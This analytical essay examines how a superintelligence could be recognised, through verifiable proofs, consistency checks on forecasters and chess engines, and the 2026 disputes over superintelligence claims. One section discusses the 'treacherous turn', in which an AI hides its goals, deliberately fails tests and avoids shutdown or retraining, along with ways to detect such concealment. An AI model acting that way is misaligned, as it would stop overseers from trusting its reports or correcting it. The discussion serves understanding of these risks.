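*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that people can predict what some programs will do, even though no procedure can do this for every program. Its example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Engineers have also proved much more complicated programs correct, including an operating system. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for alignment, which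 is roughly whether an AI does what people want. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but engineers could build an AI from operations already proved to be aligned.

The Busy Beaver puzzle shows how much people can settle about particular programs. It asks how long a Turing machine, a very simple imaginary computer, with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. Alfonseca and colleagues used the puzzle in their preprint to illustrate how hard such questions are. At the time, about 40 five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it.

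*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled every five-state case. It lists 181,385,789 machines and proves whether each one stops. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. General methods dealt with nearly all the machines, but 13 needed individual proofs. One of those 13 machines runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop, so nobody could have found the answer by watching it run. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state result.

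Some six-state Turing machines already seem hard to analyse mathematically, and a large AI model is far more complicated, so a proof that a particular AI is superintelligent is unlikely. But people rarely need proof to judge ability. They judge a surgeon or a chess player by a record of results, which can be strong evidence without being proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people confidently run everyday software without a formal guarantee of safety, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. This is a reasonable worry about safety, where one mistake could be catastrophic. It matters less for recognising ability, because people can usually correct a mistaken judgement when they get more evidence.

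### Checking and finding

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. One way to find them is to divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, until one goes in exactly. This takes 23 divisions. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

A cleverer person might factor 8,051 by noticing that it is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Someone who would never have spotted this can still check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

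As numbers get larger, finding their prime factors becomes much harder than checking them. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a method that would let ordinary computers recover the primes from the result in a reasonable time. If an AI could do this reliably, anyone with a computer could confirm its answers by multiplying the primes. This would show that the AI had a method far better than any published one for this kind of problem, but not that it was good at anything else.

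Mathematical proofs can also be easier to check than to find. Finding the steps may take genius, but a proof assistant, a program like Lean, can check each one by fixed rules. Blanchard and colleagues used a proof assistant called Coq, which makes it much easier for others to confirm that the proof is correct and leaves out no machine. Earlier work on the problem was harder to verify, and one attempt from 2003 relied on about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. A main contributor to the Coq proof goes by the name mxdys, and other mathematicians can trust the result without knowing who that is. They could accept a proof from a superintelligence in the same way, as they can with the formally checked part of OpenAI's 2026 results, provided that they trust the proof assistant and understand the statement it has checked.

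In other fields, people check a decision later, by its results. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have, and expert commentators wondered whether the move was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. The stone proved useful as the game developed, AlphaGo won, and experts came to admire the move.

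Experts could change their minds about the move because a game of Go ends within hours and the rules determine who has won. The move's strangeness had been little help in judging it. In the fourth game, AlphaGo made other moves that looked like mistakes, but those were mistakes, and it lost.

### When nobody can check

Long-term strategy and policy advice are much harder to judge. Suppose an AI recommends raising a country's retirement age by three years and predicts that people will be better off in 2066 as a result. Nobody can check the prediction for 40 years. Even then, nobody will know how the country would have done without the change, and people may disagree about what "better off" means.

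Benrimoh and colleagues note that political and biomedical problems, unlike those in their rediscovery test, may have more than one correct solution. They also doubt that people would recognise a superintelligence on seeing one. If two AI advisers disagreed about the retirement age, a government might just follow the more persuasive one.

Some parts of the advice are easier to test. The government could ask each adviser for hundreds of predictions about the coming year and check whose were most accurate. If a policy can work locally, the government could also try it in 50 randomly chosen towns and compare them with 50 others. But these tests work best for short-term effects, and an AI that forecasts next year's unemployment well may still be poor at 40-year strategy.

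### Consistency checks

Even when nobody knows the right answer, people can look for contradictory answers. Suppose a forecasting AI gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 70% chance of not winning. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, though nobody can yet tell which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using such contradictions to find errors in superhuman systems.

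"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect who should win, so Leela's evaluation shouldn't change. Leela scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Across 200,000 such positions, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black, then cut its estimate of Black's chance of winning from 68% to 0% after the move was played.

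An amateur could recognise these contradictions, although no amateur could beat the chess engine Leela. A contradiction is strong evidence of a mistake, but it doesn't show that a system is below human level. Language models were much less consistent than Leela when Fluri and colleagues tested them. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but in 10.9% of pairs the total was off by more than 20 percentage points.

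Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a contradiction by the risk-free profit a gambler could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of two outcomes that can't both happen. It should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the first happens, and the same for a ticket on the second. A gambler who sells it both tickets receives £1.20 and pays out at most £1.

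Their formula assumes a particular kind of betting market. If p is the forecaster's probability for an event and q is its probability for the opposite, then

violation = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The violation is zero when p and q add up to 100%. It is about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, but about 0.057 for 89% and 1%, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. The second contradiction is worse because the forecaster has in effect given odds of about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1 on the same event.

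More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation above 0.9 on some checks. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts didn't do better on other checks or become more accurate.

Later results are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tested, perhaps because it compared different outcomes of the same event. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, still found contradictions when they put related questions separately to a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. They trained a second model to compare the forecaster's reasoning across these questions, which reduced the measured contradictions by 82% to 90% and the forecasting error by 9.3%. A language model without this training removed every measured contradiction but increased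 the error by about 4%.

A system can be perfectly consistent and still forecast badly. If it answers 50% to every question, its probabilities for an event and its opposite will always add up to 100%, but its forecasts won't show which events are more likely. Consistency checks are therefore more useful for challenging a claim of superintelligence than for supporting one.

### A superintelligence that hides

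Checking answers and looking for contradictions both work best if the system is trying to do well. Bostrom's 2014 book describes a danger he calls the "treacherous turn", in which an AI has a reason to mislead people. If its goal conflicts with what its developers want, it serves that goal best by cooperating while it is weak enough for them to switch off or retrain. Once it is too strong for them to stop, that reason is gone, and its behaviour may change without warning. Until then, it behaves just as a well-meaning AI would, so watching it cooperate for longer does little to distinguish the two.

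Bostrom suggests that an AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid alarming people. Models can underperform in tests, so a low score doesn't prove low ability.

A superintelligence would find it difficult to hide successfully. It would need a goal that discovery would threaten, and it would have to recognise when people were watching and avoid giving itself away. A weaker version might try to hide and get caught, which would warn its developers. They might miss that warning if the AI improved very quickly, or if they trained away the suspicious behaviour without removing its cause.

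In *The revelation of superintelligence* (2020), Szocik, Tkacz and Gulczyński question whether a superintelligence would have a motive to hide. They argue that the survival instinct belongs to living organisms and doesn't follow from intelligence, so a superintelligence might know how to protect itself without caring whether it survived. If it did care, they expect it to choose carefully when and where to reveal itself, perhaps after securing its energy supply. It might also reveal itself only to particular people, as God does in the Bible. They acknowledge that this is speculation.

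In Bostrom's argument, even an AI without a survival instinct would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't pursue most goals afterwards. The argument assumes that the AI pursues a goal over a long period. A system that only answered the question in front of it might neither hide nor announce itself.

People could recognise a superintelligence much more easily if it chose to demonstrate its ability by solving many problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, in one field after another. An announcement that it is superintelligent would be poor evidence, since any chatbot can write one.

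### Can the absence of signs support the hypothesis?

We would expect to see no signs of a superintelligence whether one was hiding or none existed, so a lack of signs is not evidence that one is hiding.

Suppose a person starts with a 1% probability that a superintelligence exists and acts openly, a 1% probability that one exists and hides perfectly, and a 98% probability that none exists. For simplicity, suppose that only an open superintelligence would produce a sign. If no sign appears, the person can rule out the open one. The probability of a hidden one then rises only slightly, from 1% to 1 ÷ 99, or about 1.01%, and the total probability of superintelligence falls from 2% to about 1%.

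One of the checks used by Paleka and colleagues explains why it has to fall:

P(superintelligence) = P(superintelligence if a sign appears) × P(sign) + P(superintelligence if no sign appears) × P(no sign)

The present probability is a weighted average of the two probabilities the person might hold later. In the example, 2% = 100% × 1% + 1.01% × 99%. So if seeing a sign would raise the probability, seeing none must lower it. Someone who would become more convinced in both cases is inconsistent, much like the forecaster whose probabilities added up to 120%.

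If a hypothesis predicts no sign of any kind, the absence of signs can't give it much support. General evidence about AI could still make the hypothesis more or less plausible. For example, a secret superintelligence would be less likely if the best known models were still far from AGI.

A more realistic hidden superintelligence would probably leave some traces, because it would need a lot of computing power and electricity. Investigators could compare a data centre's power use with the work its owner reports. They could also train a suspect model on a few correct answers and see whether its score rises far more than such brief training could explain. If these checks find nothing, each claim that the AI must have hidden that evidence too brings the hypothesis closer to one that predicts no trace, which no investigation could support.

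## Why do people disagree about whether the signs have already appeared?

People disagree about whether signs of superintelligence have appeared, mainly because they define the term differently and demand different amounts of proof. In 2026 several prominent people said superintelligence, or a related event called the "singularity", had arrived or was arriving. Several scientists replied that it hadn't. Many people on both sides have money or a reputation at stake, but this explains less of the disagreement than one might expect.

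### The signs people expected

In Alan Turing's imitation game, proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then tries to tell which is which. Turing meant the game to replace the vague question of whether machines can think, not to test for superintelligence. A very capable machine would have to hide some of its ability, since a judge could easily spot a player that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly. Researchers have claimed for years that AI can pass. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that the game is "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence", and that what it takes to convince people keeps changing.

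Chess seemed a better sign because it has clear winners and people thought it required deep reasoning. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human thought. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess.

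The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge looked for changes in society instead. In a 1993 essay he described the singularity, a point beyond which people can no longer predict or control the course of technology. He expected its symptoms to include machines taking over increasingly skilled jobs and ideas spreading ever faster. Ordinary software and the internet have since produced some of both, so these changes are weak signs of superintelligence. Vinge also thought the event that set off the singularity would probably surprise even the researchers involved.

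Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI. He cited a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Of the people who waited alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In Yudkowsky's view, people in a building can often already see smoke, and an alarm mainly lets them leave without looking foolish. He expected no AI achievement to do the same, because people could always say that the latest one didn't count.

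In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, was more optimistic about warnings. He proposed several early warning signs of human-level AI, which he called "canaries", including AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Even if all of them appeared, they wouldn't show that a superintelligence existed. They can also be hard to judge. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but no car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, so whether this sign has appeared depends on what counts as "fully" self-driving.

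### The AI effect and the opposite mistake

Achievements often stop counting as intelligence once machines manage them. This is known as the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is often credited with saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The economist Noah Smith gives an example in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*. A hundred years ago, most people would probably have counted fast arithmetic and a good memory as intelligence. After computers became far better than people at both, people began to use the word for what computers still couldn't do, such as holding a conversation.

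People are sometimes right to drop a sign. Before 1997, people could reasonably think that only a broadly intelligent machine could beat Kasparov at chess, so the sign would have had a high likelihood ratio. Deep Blue showed that a machine with no other abilities could do it, so the ratio fell. The AI effect is a mistake when someone drops a sign only because a machine has shown it, without learning that it takes less intelligence than they thought.

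One mistake is to lower the definition of superintelligence until an existing system meets it. Suppose an AI performs as well as a good professional in nearly every field. Someone who defines superintelligence as expert performance would say it has arrived. Someone using Bostrom's definition would say it hasn't, because the AI would have to greatly exceed human performance. The two could agree about everything the AI can do and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

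Writing down the signs in advance, along with what would count as meeting each one, protects against both mistakes. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did this fairly well for the ten tasks in their bet, but the criteria in the longest public list are much looser.

### A checklist of 50 signs

Alan Thompson, an Australian AI commentator, published his checklist in November 2024 and has updated it since. The first 21 items mostly concern discoveries, medicine and energy, including a major new mathematical proof and a new element for the periodic table. The next 11 cover government and the economy, including an AI-run company worth $1 billion. The last 18 cover the physical world, from a million humanoid robots in workplaces to faster-than-light travel.

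Many of these signs would be poor tests even if Thompson measured them perfectly. A country could introduce a universal basic income without a superintelligence, because that is a political decision. If faster-than-light travel is physically impossible, as most physicists think, a superintelligence could never achieve it.

Thompson marks each item on his list "not achieved", "partially achieved" or "achieved". He gives a partial mark for documented progress towards an item, which can include funded programmes and research infrastructure. In August 2026 he corrected the list by giving partial marks to nine items because of the Genesis Mission, a US government science programme. A government can fund research whether or not superintelligence exists, so a partial mark based on funding is almost no evidence either way.

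Some events that Thompson has logged as partial progress are a very long way from the item itself:

| Item | Event logged as partial progress |
|---|---|
| AI performs 100 million surgeries without human help | An AI agent operated on one mouse while a vet approved every irreversible step |
| Self-driving cars are standard and people may not drive | GPT-6 Astra drove a car round a 134.7-metre course in 5 minutes 22 seconds |
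| AI primarily governs a country | The United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to help write laws |
| First colony on another planet | Claude helped an engineer find a possible planet about 218 light-years away |

The car averaged about 1.5 kilometres per hour, with a human supervisor ready to brake. This was still an achievement for a language model, since no other model finished the course. But the table shows why a growing number of partial marks is weak evidence of how close any item is to being fully met.

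Thompson corrects his mistakes in public. In November 2026 he logged a report that 48 AI agents had found an unrecorded Maya site in Mexico. He withdrew it after learning that researchers had already mapped the site in a 2025 paper, which the agents had missed.

Thompson also sets an unusually low bar for superintelligence. He defines it as a machine that performs "at the level of an expert human in practically any field", and AGI as one that performs at the level of an average person. Under the Google DeepMind framework, a general system that matched the top 10% of skilled adults would be only an "Expert" AGI, two levels below superintelligence. Elsewhere on the same page, Thompson describes superintelligence much more strictly, as surpassing the most gifted human minds.

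In practice, Thompson often uses a third standard, based on two exams. He considers a model likely to be superintelligent if it scores above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 PhD-level questions, and above 90% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first to pass both thresholds, in February 2026, with scores of 53.1% and 91.3%. Thompson therefore calls it an early superintelligence, though he notes that it can't keep learning. This rule is easy to apply, but answering exam questions doesn't show that a model can run a clinical trial or negotiate a treaty as well as an expert. He can therefore claim on his page that superintelligence has arrived while also listing dozens of things it should eventually do.

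### The claims of 2026

The table compares four claims made in 2026 with two replies. Alexandr Wang is the chief AI officer of Meta, which owns Facebook.

| Person and position | What the word means | Evidence | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah Smith, March: superintelligence is here | AI that can do mental tasks no human can | Speed, memory, wide knowledge and new proofs | AI far exceeds people at some important tasks |
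| Sam Altman, July: we are in the singularity | Not stated in the remark | Not stated in the remark | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, summer and November: the singularity, then superintelligence, has arrived | Not stated | Hacking and mathematics | Not stated |
| Alexandr Wang, November: superintelligence is arriving | AI that greatly surpasses people in every field | A famous proof, coding, hacking skills and agents | AI succeeds at something harder than most human work |
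| Gary Marcus: it hasn't arrived | Good's ultraintelligent machine | AI can do no more than two of his ten tasks | AI matches or beats the best people across a wide range |
| Anil Seth: it hasn't arrived | AI that is good at everything and changes everything | AI is still uneven | People can be sure only in hindsight |

Smith gives the most careful argument for the view that superintelligence is already here. He thinks computers, which already had superhuman speed and memory, became superintelligent when language models let them handle language and concepts about as well as people. With these abilities combined, they can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, which no human can do. He points out that AI tools had helped move about 100 of the Erdős problems into the "solved" column since the previous October. Most of that help was literature searching, but in at least two cases a model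 produced an original proof with little human input.

Smith admits that AI is still worse than people at some things, but he thinks human intelligence has gaps too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than we do, and nobody concludes from this that humans aren't intelligent. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single weakness disqualifies a machine. However, Smith thinks AI may never become much better than thoughtful people at judgement or taste, and a machine that only equalled people at those wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition.

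On a podcast on 25 July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*). OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack days earlier. Musk made a similar claim that summer, citing AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems. These events are real, but "singularity" usually means that people can no longer predict or control technology in general, and neither the hacking nor the mathematics shows that.

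In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus called the idea that we have reached it "laughable". He understands the singularity as a step beyond AGI, to a machine that can do anything an expert can and much more. By his count, AI could do at most two of the ten tasks in his bet. If he was right, that was strong evidence that superintelligence had not yet appeared, by any definition that requires broad ability.

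Seth argued that the feeling of living through a turning point isn't evidence of one. On an exponential curve, the future always looks steep and the past always looks flat, so people would have this feeling at any point on it. For example, if something doubles every year from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, each increase is twice as large as the one before. His argument doesn't answer someone who offers other evidence, such as a particular discovery.

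### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

Few people dispute that the proof is correct. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, which computers can check. About a day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his own check at the University of Waterloo, which included a second, independently written checking program, found no errors.

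Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks people had named this proof in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI more often than any other mathematical result. A week before the proof, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution in about 2035. Mowshowitz notes that some of them rarely update their predictions, so the real expectation was probably somewhat sooner. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can test definitively, including making better AI.

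Wang went further in a long post on 22 November, arguing that AI had already passed the raw intelligence needed for everyday engineering and business when it aced a mathematics competition in late 2024. He said it was slow to take over that work because it lacked know-how and practical connections. In his view, proving the Riemann hypothesis is harder than the thinking that nearly any other field requires, so intelligence is no longer the obstacle in those fields either. The remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He expects AI to automate AI research and then greatly surpass people in every field.

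This argument depends on a single scale of difficulty on which a proof ranks above, say, running a hospital. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject such a scale, and human abilities don't fit one, since great mathematicians aren't automatically good managers. Wang could reply that a mathematician has only one lifetime to learn management, while an AI can study everything at once. But if so, being good at a job depends largely on learning the "know-how", which AI hasn't finished doing. Wang's word was "arriving", so he was making a forecast.

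On the same day, Musk said that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. He was replying to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, but he didn't name the model he meant or offer specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, mocked the claim. He pointed out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots can't come close to what an untrained 8-year-old can do. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes two replies from the public, one that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and another that driverless taxis already carry customers. Both are fair, but neither shows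 that AI can drive everywhere. LeCun's robot example is weaker, because most definitions of superintelligence cover only cognitive tasks, and a robot may fail because of clumsy hands.

Marcus, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed AGI. He argued that Claude needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He added that Claude relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics that people had built over years, and that biology and business have nothing similar. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory, a great achievement that didn't lead to much else.

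Alpöge's account partly supports Marcus. Alpöge writes that he chose the general approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His guidance mattered, but Claude might have succeeded without it. To find out, someone would have to give the problem to Claude alone, or to Claude and a less gifted mathematician. The comparison with Deep Blue is also imperfect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and design proteins. Marcus has a stronger argument when he says that the method may not work where a computer can't check the answer.

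Yudkowsky's 2017 argument fits what happened, because people still disagreed about what a sign meant after it had been named in advance and then appeared. But they would also have disagreed if the proof were poor evidence of general intelligence, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that anyone is ignoring a real warning.

### Money and reputations

Several of the people who announced superintelligence would profit if others believed them. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, mostly because of AI, according to Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in January that it would be a big year for "personal superintelligence". Xataka's *El jefe de IA de Meta duda de que podamos controlar* reports that some readers therefore saw Wang's post as a story he has to promote as head of Meta's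 superintelligence laboratory.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the broader charge that the very idea of conscious machines is a tactic for promoting commercial products, according to Live Science. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, extends the criticism to people who warn that AI will destroy humanity, because such warnings also make the technology sound powerful. An opinion article from ITWeb complains that AI's dangers, like its promise before them, have become a reason to ask for money.

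Some warnings may be meant to make a company's products sound impressive, but this is a poor explanation of warnings from people who resign. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence, CBS News reports. A person who leaves gives up a salary and has less reason to promote the company's products, though former employees can still gain attention or defend views they have already published. Coxon was warning about a machine that companies might build, so his resignation isn't evidence that one exists.

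Sceptics also have a stake in the answer. Marcus has a bet to win and has built much of his public reputation on doubting language models. LeCun co-founded a company developing an alternative to language models.

Sometimes a contract makes a company's financial interest in the answer explicit. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, which meant OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. An outside panel was a sensible way to stop either company from deciding alone, but the announcement didn't say what test the panel would use. The agreement also covered only AGI, and nobody has a comparable arrangement for claims of superintelligence.

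### Does interest explain the disagreement?

If financial interest explained the disagreement, people with similar financial interests would mostly agree. There is some evidence that they do. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI than researchers at leading AI companies. But company researchers can also see unreleased models, and people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies. The interviews therefore don't show how much of the difference, if any, is due to financial interest.

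People's jobs and their views on developing superintelligence don't reliably predict what they say about the signs. Musk said superintelligence had arrived, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote eight days later that AI couldn't yet build its own successor. Smith, who doesn't run an AI company, announced superintelligence eight months before Wang said it was on its way. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence, yet he takes the Riemann proof about as seriously as Wang does. Academics disagree too. CBS News quotes Max Tegmark of MIT saying we are "getting so close to being outsmarted" and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute saying today's systems are "nowhere near" matching people's general capabilities.

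Wang's post doesn't look like simple advertising either. He was praising a rival's model, and Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* notes that Meta's own models are behind. He also repeated Zuckerberg's call for companies to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on AI that improves itself. One could reply that such a limit would suit a company that is behind. But if boasting, warning and praising a competitor all count as marketing, the marketing theory fits anything an executive might say, so no statement can be evidence for it.

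A better way to test how much people's interests matter is to hold the definition fixed and see how much disagreement remains. If Smith had to use Bostrom's definition, he would probably say superintelligence hasn't arrived, because he accepts that AI isn't better than people at everything. If Marcus had to use Smith's, he could hardly deny that AI reads faster than any human. Most of their disagreement would disappear, even though their interests would be the same.

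Wang and Marcus disagree less than their tone suggests. Both think that AI's success in mathematics hasn't yet spread to every other field, and that the other fields lack something mathematics has. Wang considers this a practical gap that AI will soon close, while Marcus thinks it may reflect a basic limit of the current approach. Results from fields without automatic checking could settle the disagreement.

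Self-interest probably has more effect on what evidence people see. After OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the company hadn't disclosed its procedure or its failure rate. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean, and that outsiders couldn't tell which. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such details secret, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. Without them, even people who agree on a definition can reasonably reach different conclusions.
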